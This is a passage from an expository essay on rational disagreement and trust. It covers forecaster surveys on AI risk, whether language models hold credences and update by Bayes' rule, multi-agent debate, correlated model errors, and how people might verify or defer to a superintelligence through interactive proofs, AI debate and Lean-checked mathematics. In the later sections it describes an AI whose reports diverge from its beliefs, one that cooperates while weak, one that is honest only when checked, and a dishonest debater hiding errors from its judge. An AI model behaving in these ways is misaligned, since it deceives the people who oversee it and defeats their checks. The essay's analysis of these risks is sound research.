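The superforecasters had also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

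These results are a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of AI progress. They are a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction, because someone can expect rapid progress and still doubt that AI will kill everyone. The three benchmarks also aren't independent tests of the forecasters, since the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

### Where informed forecasters stand in 2026

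The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the two groups gave similar forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a very good professional at almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median member of each group thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

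The three-year gap between these dates is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. The experts' forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it arrives this century. Similar medians can also hide disagreement between individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported from the panel's early results that experts disagreed widely about how fast AI would change society.

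The institute also used the panel to follow the same people over time. In mid-2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

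About 74% of these people stayed within one point of their earlier answer. One point is nearly three times the original gap between the groups, so this doesn't show that they were stubborn. The narrowing also doesn't show that they now agree about extinction, since a technology can be as important as agriculture without threatening anyone's survival.

The panel members spent much less time on their answers than the 2023 participants did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. So new events may have brought these two groups closer than eight weeks of argument brought the sceptics and the concerned, though the questions were different and the panel members weren't chosen for their disagreement.

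### Could an onlooker predict who would think what?

If the participants had been ideal Bayesians with a common prior, an onlooker couldn't have predicted which way they would disagree. After one of them announced a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the other would reply with 20% in at most 1 in 200 such conversations, and with 2.4% in at most 1 in 24.

In the 2023 project, the lowest final estimate from any concerned participant was 2.4%, and the highest from any sceptic was 2%. Every sceptic therefore finished below every concerned participant, and an onlooker who bet on this at the start would have won.

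Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because they disagreed, which could in principle have filled the project with one-in-200 cases. The tournament is better evidence on this point, because the institute chose its two groups for their expertise or forecasting record, and they stayed apart too. (People who already worry about AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks, but Bayesians with a common prior should have been able to allow for that.)

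Staying close to one's starting point can be reasonable. If a sceptic gives a claim a 0.1% probability, she can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will take her above 1%. If she did, her estimate should already be higher than 0.1%.

Individual forecasts can be less predictable over longer periods. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier dates in 2026. The post's author treats any hunch about how forecasters will soon change their minds as a reason to update now, as a Bayesian would.

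### Different priors, distrust or bias

When people still disagree after announcing their estimates to each other, at least one assumption of Aumann's theorem has failed. The theorem doesn't show which one, and the forecasting studies show it only in part.

The two groups in the 2023 project started from different comparisons. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden extinction was unlikely. The concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. These assumptions worked like different priors during the project, but the participants may have reached them through years of reading, and nobody recorded what they believed before that. So the study can't show whether they would still have disagreed if they had started with the same evidence.

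Clearer evidence of distrust is that the concerned participants and the sceptics each expected to learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. One proposed crux was whether, by 2030, at least three of five well-known AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. The sceptics' own best crux was whether superforecasters would become much more worried.

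Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in those people's reasoning than a wish to fit in, but they haven't separated the two explanations. The pattern could be rational. The sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments in general, so they had little reason to update when people who relied on such arguments changed their minds. The concerned group thought past frequencies were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. Each group therefore had an explanation for what it saw as the other's errors, as we would expect from Hanson's account of disagreement between imperfect reasoners.

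The sceptics barely changed their views, even though they were given extra reading on AI risk and could attend three question sessions with experts. Nobody measured bias directly, so they may have been stubborn, or they may have been open-minded and found the arguments weak. Even people with strong motives to keep a belief can sometimes change it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations using evidence tailored to each person lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. However, there is much less direct evidence to offer someone about a possible future extinction.

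An experiment could separate distrust of an argument's author from the other explanations. Researchers could show forecasters the same arguments about AI and tell only a randomly chosen group which side wrote them. If the forecasters who weren't told changed their forecasts more, distrust of the author would explain the difference. Any remaining disagreement could still come from different priors, bias, or distrust of that kind of argument.

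## Do today's AI systems agree with one another, and why?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often give the same answers as one another, including wrong ones. This is agreement in Aumann's sense only if the models have credences.

### Do language models have credences?

Software usually picks each word of a language model's answer at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same model can answer "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, an undated draft, argues that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to such systems because they have no beliefs. A model may write "The probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" because those words are likely to follow the text so far, without having assigned 0.7 to rain. If it seems to change its mind during a conversation, it has only computed a new output from a longer text.

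Konigsberg adds that models have no private evidence. Two copies of a model with the same prompt give different answers only by chance. Different models disagree because training gave them different ways of turning inputs into outputs. He calls both cases "pseudo-disagreement" and claims that an onlooker can learn something about the models from them but nothing about the world.

The randomness seems to be the weakest part of this argument. If a model answers "yes" in about 70% of a thousand runs, that rate is a stable number, whatever we call it. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (2022) analyses agents who communicate only by random draws from their posteriors. It offers these agents as a model of language models, and draws on psychological research that describes people the same way.

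The claim about the world is also too strong. Suppose model A answers 90% of some kind of yes-or-no question correctly and model B answers 60%, with independent errors. If A answers "yes", an onlooker who gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 should move to 0.9. If B then answers "no", the onlooker should drop to about 0.86, without needing to decide whether either model believes anything. Konigsberg mentions that a thermometer tracks temperature without having beliefs, but two thermometers that disagree still give us evidence about the temperature.

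A model can learn from another model that differs from it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes.

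Konigsberg's point about consistency is harder to answer. Aumann's theorem concerns credences in claims, but a model may contradict itself when someone rephrases the question. He accepts that researchers have found internal states in models that track whether statements are true, but replies that a model's output needn't match those states, because later training can make the two diverge. Experiments can test whether a model's answers depend on such states.

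### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) devised a task simple enough for a program to calculate an ideal Bayesian's credences exactly. A simulated traveller has one of 624 possible sets of fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller chose. The table gives the percentage of new choices that each reasoner predicted correctly. Random guessing would get 33%.

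| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| People (with 48 of the travellers) | 39 | 47 |
| Ideal Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57 | 76 |

Most models learned little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor giving them thirty rounds helped much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

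Training on the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because the guesses show what to recommend when there is still little evidence. The trained models also got better at recommending hotels and online shopping products, though they hadn't been trained on either task. All the models in the table are now old, so their scores are of little use for judging current ones. The more lasting result is that a small model can learn to update much more like a Bayesian.

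In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) applied probes to the three versions of Gemma. Probes are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity. In both trained versions, the probes could partly recover the credences that an ideal Bayesian would have about the traveller's preferences, and they were more accurate in the version trained on the Bayesian program's guesses. They could not recover these credences in the original Gemma.

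A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered the internal states. When they inserted a different starting belief about the traveller into the Bayesian-trained version, its recommendations changed somewhat. When they copied that version's internal beliefs into the one trained on correct answers, the latter chose more like an ideal Bayesian, though still not as well as the Bayesian-trained version.

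So at least one language model has internal states that are about something outside the text, change with evidence and influence what it recommends. That is a good part of what Konigsberg says models lack. But these states only partly influenced the recommendations, and the accuracy of the beliefs that the probes found in a given conversation didn't predict how close the model's choices came to the ideal. The original Gemma, which had ordinary training, showed no such states on this task, so a model may have something like credences on one topic and not on another.

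### Reasoning that favours the first opinion

An ideal Bayesian can't predict which way its credence will move. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds when language models reason at length. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, about future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at each stage.

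The Martingale Score is the slope *M* in

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant.

The score should be zero for an ideal Bayesian whose prior fits the questions. A score of 0.1 means that, in a single step of reasoning, a belief that starts at 0.9 moves on average 0.08 further upward than one that starts at 0.1. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for future events, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Instructions to think critically hardly changed the overall average.

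Some of this might be due to writing style. A model that opens with a neutral discussion and ends with a verdict would seem to grow more confident, even if the verdict was settled from the start. A Bayesian whose first impressions were too cautious would also drift predictably, but it would become more accurate as it did. He et al. found that scores further from zero were associated with less accurate forecasts of future events, which suggests that the drift isn't just a correction of excess caution.

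Drift like this would make agreement harder for two models that start on opposite sides of a question. If the slope for a single question is also 0.1, a gap of 0.20 between their credences would grow to 0.22 after one step, even though neither model received new evidence.

### What debate adds to a vote

Developers sometimes have several models answer a question, show each one the others' answers and let them revise. The simplest alternative is to take the most common initial answer. If three models each have a 2/3 chance of being right and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be right 74% of the time.

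*Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that most of the benefit comes from the vote. In its mathematical model, each participant has an urn of balls, and each ball is a piece of support for an answer. The participant answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, and after each round it adds a ball for every answer it has seen. If there are three participants and each urn starts with two balls for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, then on average two of the three new balls will be for the right answer. The expected share of balls for the right answer therefore stays at 2/3 however long the debate lasts. If everyone sees every answer, they all add the same balls, so any initial differences between their urns fade and the participants come to agree without becoming more accurate on average.

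An ideal Bayesian would do better, because it can expect its credence in the right answer to rise, even though it can't expect its credence in "yes" to rise. If it starts at 0.5 and consults an instrument that is right 90% of the time, its credence in the right answer will average 0.82 afterwards. If participants' average credence in the right answer never rises, they are learning nothing useful from one another.

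The urn model assumes that participants count answers without judging them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with work by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat the vote under certain conditions, including that someone has already given a response that fits the right answer well. The two results are compatible because a good answer can spread if the other participants recognise that it is good, but not if they only count it like any other answer.

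In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate worked little better than a vote for copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B, but consistently better for copies of the newer Qwen3-4B. Even in a setting where debate beat the vote, the group sometimes failed to settle on the right answer when a participant had proposed it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that training models to criticise the answers they see can also move them steadily towards the right one.

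Another remedy is to give more weight to confident answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that this helps if models are more confident when they are right. If they aren't, it can be worse than voting. Suppose two models correctly answer "yes" with 60% confidence, and a third wrongly answers "no" with 95% confidence. A vote gives "yes", but multiplying the odds, as if the three numbers were independent and well calibrated, gives "no" a probability of about 89%.

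He and colleagues warn that models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, and cite earlier work in which models followed a group's majority instead of the truth. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) wrote in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that nobody had yet systematically studied groups of language models in which some members try to mislead the rest.

Debate also doesn't reliably stop models from drifting towards their first opinions. He et al. had two copies of a model argue opposite sides. On questions about future events, none of the 18 combinations of model and instructions showed a statistically significant drift. On questions about paper acceptance, all 18 had positive drift scores, 11 of which were statistically significant.

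### How much does a second opinion add?

Voting among models works best when they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

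Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each one only with similarly accurate models from other developers. They measured only the agreement beyond what chance would produce, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent.

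Both results may be partly due to the tests themselves. Some wrong options tempt people as well as models, so we should expect models to share wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. And if the official answer to a question is mistaken, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as making the same error. Better models would do this more often, which could explain some of the trend.

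Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions. The first gives an answer, so our credence in it is 0.80. If the second then gives the same answer, our credence should be

P(right | same answer) = P(both right) / [P(both right) + P(both give the same wrong answer)].

The table shows how the result depends on the models' errors. Only the 60% comes from Kim and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

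| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Credence after the second model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 33% | 0.98 |
| 4% | 60% | 0.96 |
| 14% | 60% | 0.90 |
| 18% | 90% | 0.83 |

In the last row, the models are both right on 78% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 16.2%, so when they agree, they are right about 83% of the time (0.78 / 0.942). The second model adds three percentage points instead of eighteen. The first two rows show that the 60% figure alone makes agreement only slightly less reliable. Agreement becomes much less reliable when the models also fail on the same questions.

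If a common misconception leads every model to the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, a vote among them can be right at most 90% of the time, however many models vote.

Shared errors also affect how models assess each other. Goel and colleagues had the large model Qwen2.5-72B mark other models' written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

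### Shared training or a shared world

Models might agree because they learned from much of the same text, because developers trained them in similar ways, or because they all describe the same world well. The last explanation works best when they agree on a true answer. Two good maps of a country match because it has only one coastline, but if both show the same nonexistent island, one mapmaker probably copied the other or both used the same bad source.

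The evidence doesn't yet show how much each cause contributes. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards shared errors was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions, which suggests that training methods contribute. They also found that even a very different architecture might not make models' errors more diverse. Researchers could separate the causes by training similar networks on text that doesn't overlap, and very different networks on the same text, and comparing their mistakes.

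Requests with no right answer should help show why models agree, because facts can't explain similar responses to them. Wenger and Kenett, quoted by Kim and colleagues, found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that this similarity is widespread. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses supposedly fell into just two groups.

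Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the responses and didn't find two groups. They also objected that the original study had compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. A stricter comparison removed much, but not all, of the effect, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so some of the sameness may come from how people word their prompts.

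The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the boldest form of the idea that models converge because they share a world. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if one learned from images and another from text, because they approach the same statistical description of reality.

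*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested this more strictly. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that similarity scores can rise just because models are bigger or because researchers compare many layers. The stricter test shuffles the data to measure how high the scores would be by chance. After this correction, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

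Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed a real trend because of how it handles the best match among many layers. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is also no consensus on what the representations would be converging to, and that the similarity between two models depends partly on the data used to compare them.

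Two models with similar representations could still have different credences. For example, both could represent a gas in a planet's atmosphere as similar to other possible signs of life, but disagree about whether life there is likely.

### Would far more capable systems be different?

Poor updating on tasks like choosing flights seems unlikely to last, since training small models on a Bayesian program's guesses removed most of the problem. The drift towards first opinions may be harder to remove. It was strongest on contested questions of opinion, where developers have no agreed answers to train a model on. He et al. didn't systematically study models trained by trial and error to reason at length. This kind of training is now common, so the drift could be larger or smaller in current systems.

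The urn result is mathematical, so it would also apply to superintelligences if they only counted each other's answers. But they would presumably be much better at checking arguments. If the question were how to factor a large number, one participant with the right answer could convince all the others at once. They might do no better than the small models on questions where nobody can check the answer.

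Shared errors could become more or less common. If the trend that Kim and Goel found continues, and companies go on using similar data and methods, superintelligences from different companies may make many of the same errors. Experiments and proofs would expose some of these, and the companies could correct them. Errors would be most likely to remain on questions that no experiment or proof has settled. An observer could use settled questions to measure how often the systems are wrong together, but the rate might be different on unsettled ones. If three superintelligences agreed that a distant planet had life, the observer wouldn't know whether to count this as three independent opinions or as little more than one.

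## How can a person come to share a far more capable AI's belief for good reasons?

Suppose a superintelligence tells a woman that a distant planet has life. She could check the claim, defer to the AI because she thinks it is reliable, or let its arguments persuade her. She might end up with the same credence in each case, but her reasons would not be equally good.

### Checking an answer one could not have found

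Alice couldn't have found Bob's two 300-digit prime factors herself, but her computer can multiply them and confirm his answer in a tiny fraction of a second. Many other problems, including large sudoku grids, are also hard to solve but easy to check. When the AI gives an answer that people can check this way, they don't have to rely on its honesty, because a wrong answer will fail the check.

Some true claims have no proof short enough to give a person. For example, if an AI claims that White can force a win from some chess position within forty moves, a complete plan for White has to cover every reply Black could make. But a person may still be able to ask the AI questions that it could answer reliably only if its claim were true.

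Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and an AI with a camera claims that one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks the AI whether she did. If the balls differ in colour, the AI can be right every time. If they are identical, it can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. Even if her initial credence that the balls differed was only 0.01, 20 correct answers would raise it to about 0.9999.

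She still won't know what red looks like. Strictly, she won't even know that the balls differ in colour, because the AI could also pass by noticing a scratch she had missed. And if it could see her hands in a mirror, it would pass even if the balls were identical.

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. The class IP contains every yes-or-no problem that a checker with limited time can settle by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover must be able to convince her of the right answer and have almost no chance of convincing her of a wrong one. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP is the same as PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out who wins many board games, provided the number of moves is limited. Solving such a problem might take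 longer than the age of the universe, but the checker could still verify the answer.

Shamir built on a method for checking enormous sums. Suppose a light goes on if at least one of two switches is on, and the prover claims that three of the four possible settings turn it on. If x and y stand for the switches, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the formula x + y − xy equals 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. So the prover has to show that the formula's values for the four settings add up to 3.

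1. The prover adds up the formula over both values of y and sends the result, x + 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for x, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. She picks a random number for x, say 5, although no switch has a position 5. Since x + 1 is now 6, the prover has to show that the original formula with x = 5 adds up to 6 over both values of y. It sends 5 − 4y, which gives 5 and 1.
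3. She picks a random number for y, say 2, so 5 − 4y is −3. She then puts x = 5 and y = 2 into the original formula herself, also gets −3, and accepts the claim.

If the prover had claimed that four settings turn the light on, it would have needed a different formula in step 1, such as 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The graphs of 2x + 1 and the true formula, x + 1, are straight lines that cross only once, so at almost any random x the false formula gives a false value (11 instead of 6 at x = 5). The prover then has to make another false claim to defend that value. In the last step, the checker does the calculation herself and almost certainly catches the false claim.

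With two switches she could simply have counted. With 300 switches she could never count all the settings, but she would need only 300 rounds. (Complicated circuits give curves instead of straight lines, but these also cross only a limited number of times.)

### Debate before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training them to win. In theory, if both AIs play as well as possible, a judge who can settle only easy questions will reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

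Suppose the AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with a billion steps. The first states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. The second either disputes this or accepts it and disputes what happened afterwards. They repeat this with the disputed half. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

However, many questions that people would want AIs to debate, such as whether a treatment plan is humane, include steps that only a person can judge. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, notes that IP = PSPACE does not carry over to problems that consult human judgement as a black box, which one can query but not look inside. The checker in the switch example could try x = 5 because she had a formula, but nobody has one for human judgement. It makes no sense to ask a person how humane a plan would be if one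 of its yes-or-no features equalled 5.

Splitting a calculation in half still works in such cases, because the final disputed step can be a question for the judge. But in the original scheme, an honest AI might need an impossible amount of computation to defend the truth. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version in which the honest AI needs only a reasonable amount, even if its opponent has far more. Nayebi objects that this version doesn't cover problems whose solutions have no record short enough for a human to verify. He adds that debate requires the human's judgements to be correct and unbiased.

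A dishonest AI can also hide an error by splitting a false argument into a thousand plausible steps, so that neither side can tell which step is wrong. A judge who checked one step at random would find the error one time in a thousand. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed having the opponent give each step a probability instead of naming the faulty one. They proved that an honest AI can then win without much more computation than a dishonest one, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

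Most trials with human judges have used questions about a long story that the debaters have read and the judge hasn't. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading two short rounds of arguments didn't help judges who had little time. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues reported better results from longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

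In these trials, the debaters' main advantage over the judge was having read the story, and they could support their claims with quotations the judge could trust. A superintelligence's advantage would often be better reasoning, and it might have no comparable evidence to offer.

### OpenAI's mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof.

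If the proof-checking program Lean accepts a proof, it hardly matters how long or obscure the proof is, or whether its author can be trusted. But as with the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, people still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. If someone forgot to write "positive", Lean could accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a counterexample.

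Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, though it can require an expert if the statement depends on many technical definitions. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The paper that people read may also differ from the proof that Lean has checked. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof didn't match the written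 one. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

Outside checking seems to have gone furthest with a result announced on 26 October, that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, having checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished. They have good reason to believe the theorem even though they can't fully explain why it is true.

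OpenAI set up this committee itself. An advisory group of mathematicians has recommended that AI companies not choose particular people to see results early, because the choice may be biased and the experts' reputation may make the company look more credible (UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*). But OpenAI's committee has published the Lean code, so other experts can repeat its check.

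The October results also include a Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for as long as he has known her, told him the paper read like something written by a person on psychedelics.

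People have much less reason to believe the results that lack a Lean proof. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

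Few outsiders have had time to examine the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. By contrast, Quartz reported that all ten of the earlier results OpenAI announced in August had Lean proofs with no gaps.

Someone who reads only the news may not learn what the experts have concluded. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the advisory group had "confirmed" the October results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI's announcement mentions only that the company consulted the group about how to release them.

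### Deferring to a better reasoner

Most people can't check a formal statement about quantum fields, so they have to trust someone who can. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, and that we should therefore defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

The simplest rule for deferring is to adopt a calibrated expert's credence:

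P(claim | the expert's credence in the claim is p) = p.

If a calibrated AI gives a claim a credence of 0.7, and a person knows nothing else that bears on the matter, her credence should be 0.7 too. If she does know something else, the rule needs adjusting. Suppose the AI gives rain a credence of 0.7, but she can see dark clouds that it can't. If such clouds are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, whatever evidence the AI has, she should move to about 0.82. A simpler method is to tell the AI about the clouds and adopt its new credence.

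The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished experts who have more information from experts who are better at judging what information shows. A superintelligence might be both kinds of expert. A person should defer to its judgement of the evidence even when she has seen something it hasn't, as long as she asks what its credence would be given everything she knows.

Bostrom's argument is about what the AI believes, but people have only what it tells them. If training rewarded answers that people liked to hear, the AI's statements could differ from its beliefs, and its intelligence would make the difference harder to notice. Bostrom also warned that an AI might cooperate while weak and stop once it was powerful enough. So a person needs some evidence that the AI's reports are accurate before deferring to them.

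A person can start by judging an AI's reliability from its record on settled questions. If it is right on 90 of 100 questions of some kind, its true accuracy on that kind is probably within about six percentage points of 90%. But she may not learn much from this record about its accuracy on other kinds of questions. Suppose she considers two possibilities equally likely: the AI is 90% accurate on everything, or it is 90% accurate on questions people can check and 50% accurate on the rest. Its record would look the same either way, so her credence in the AI's answer to an uncheckable yes-or-no question should be 0.7, whether she has seen a hundred correct answers or a million.

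Forecasting contests provide better evidence than exams, because nobody knows the answers when the AI gives its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called ForecastBench, which compares language models' probabilities for future events with people's forecasts. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model but the gap was shrinking.

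Success in such a contest would show that an AI can do more than repeat answers its training rewarded. It would be a good reason to trust the AI about next year's elections, but a much weaker reason to trust it about life on a distant planet, because there are no confirmed cases of such life to learn from. An AI that wanted to mislead people could also forecast honestly when it expected someone to check.

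A record can also mislead if the results that have been checked differ from the rest. The 42% of OpenAI's results that have Lean proofs may be a poor guide to the others, some of which may lack a Lean proof because they contain an error that prevented one. OpenAI has promised to add more formalisations, and the share of those attempts that fail would be a better guide to the results that remain. Asking several AIs adds less evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

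The best test would mix questions that researchers can settle with questions they can't, so that the AI couldn't tell them apart. For example, researchers could ask about the results of experiments that other scientists have completed but not published. The test still wouldn't cover questions that look different from any that scientists have settled.

### Beliefs that a person may be unable to hold

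Deference also becomes difficult if the AI's belief involves ideas that people don't have. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans serving ants, as an analogy for superintelligent AIs serving humans. In one story, the humans can only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus spreads through the colonies. In another, the humans are rewarded for killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters to kill more of them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

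An ant can't have a high credence that a fungus is killing its colony, because it has no concept of a fungus. A person who lacks a concept the AI uses could at least believe that whatever the AI means by a sentence is true. Her credence in the sentence would then match the AI's, but she would understand it no better than a young child understands E = mc² when he is sure of it because a teacher said so.

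The AI might do better to tell her what follows from its belief in terms she understands. In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans steer an infected ant away from its colony, though the ants don't know why. A person who couldn't follow an AI's theory of some disease could still understand its advice to avoid a certain food. If she also found that many of the theory's predictions were correct, she would have some evidence for it. But this evidence wouldn't help her decide between two theories that make the same predictions about everything she understands and differ about the rest.

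The gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than the one between ants and humans. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that people could eventually learn to understand everything important with the help of language, culture and AI, but he sees no reason to be confident of it. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what humans can comprehend. But people, unlike ants, can teach each other new concepts. Two centuries ago hardly anyone thought that germs caused disease, and now schoolchildren learn it. A superintelligence might be a very good teacher, though some of its ideas could take longer than a human lifetime to learn.

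### When being convinced is evidence

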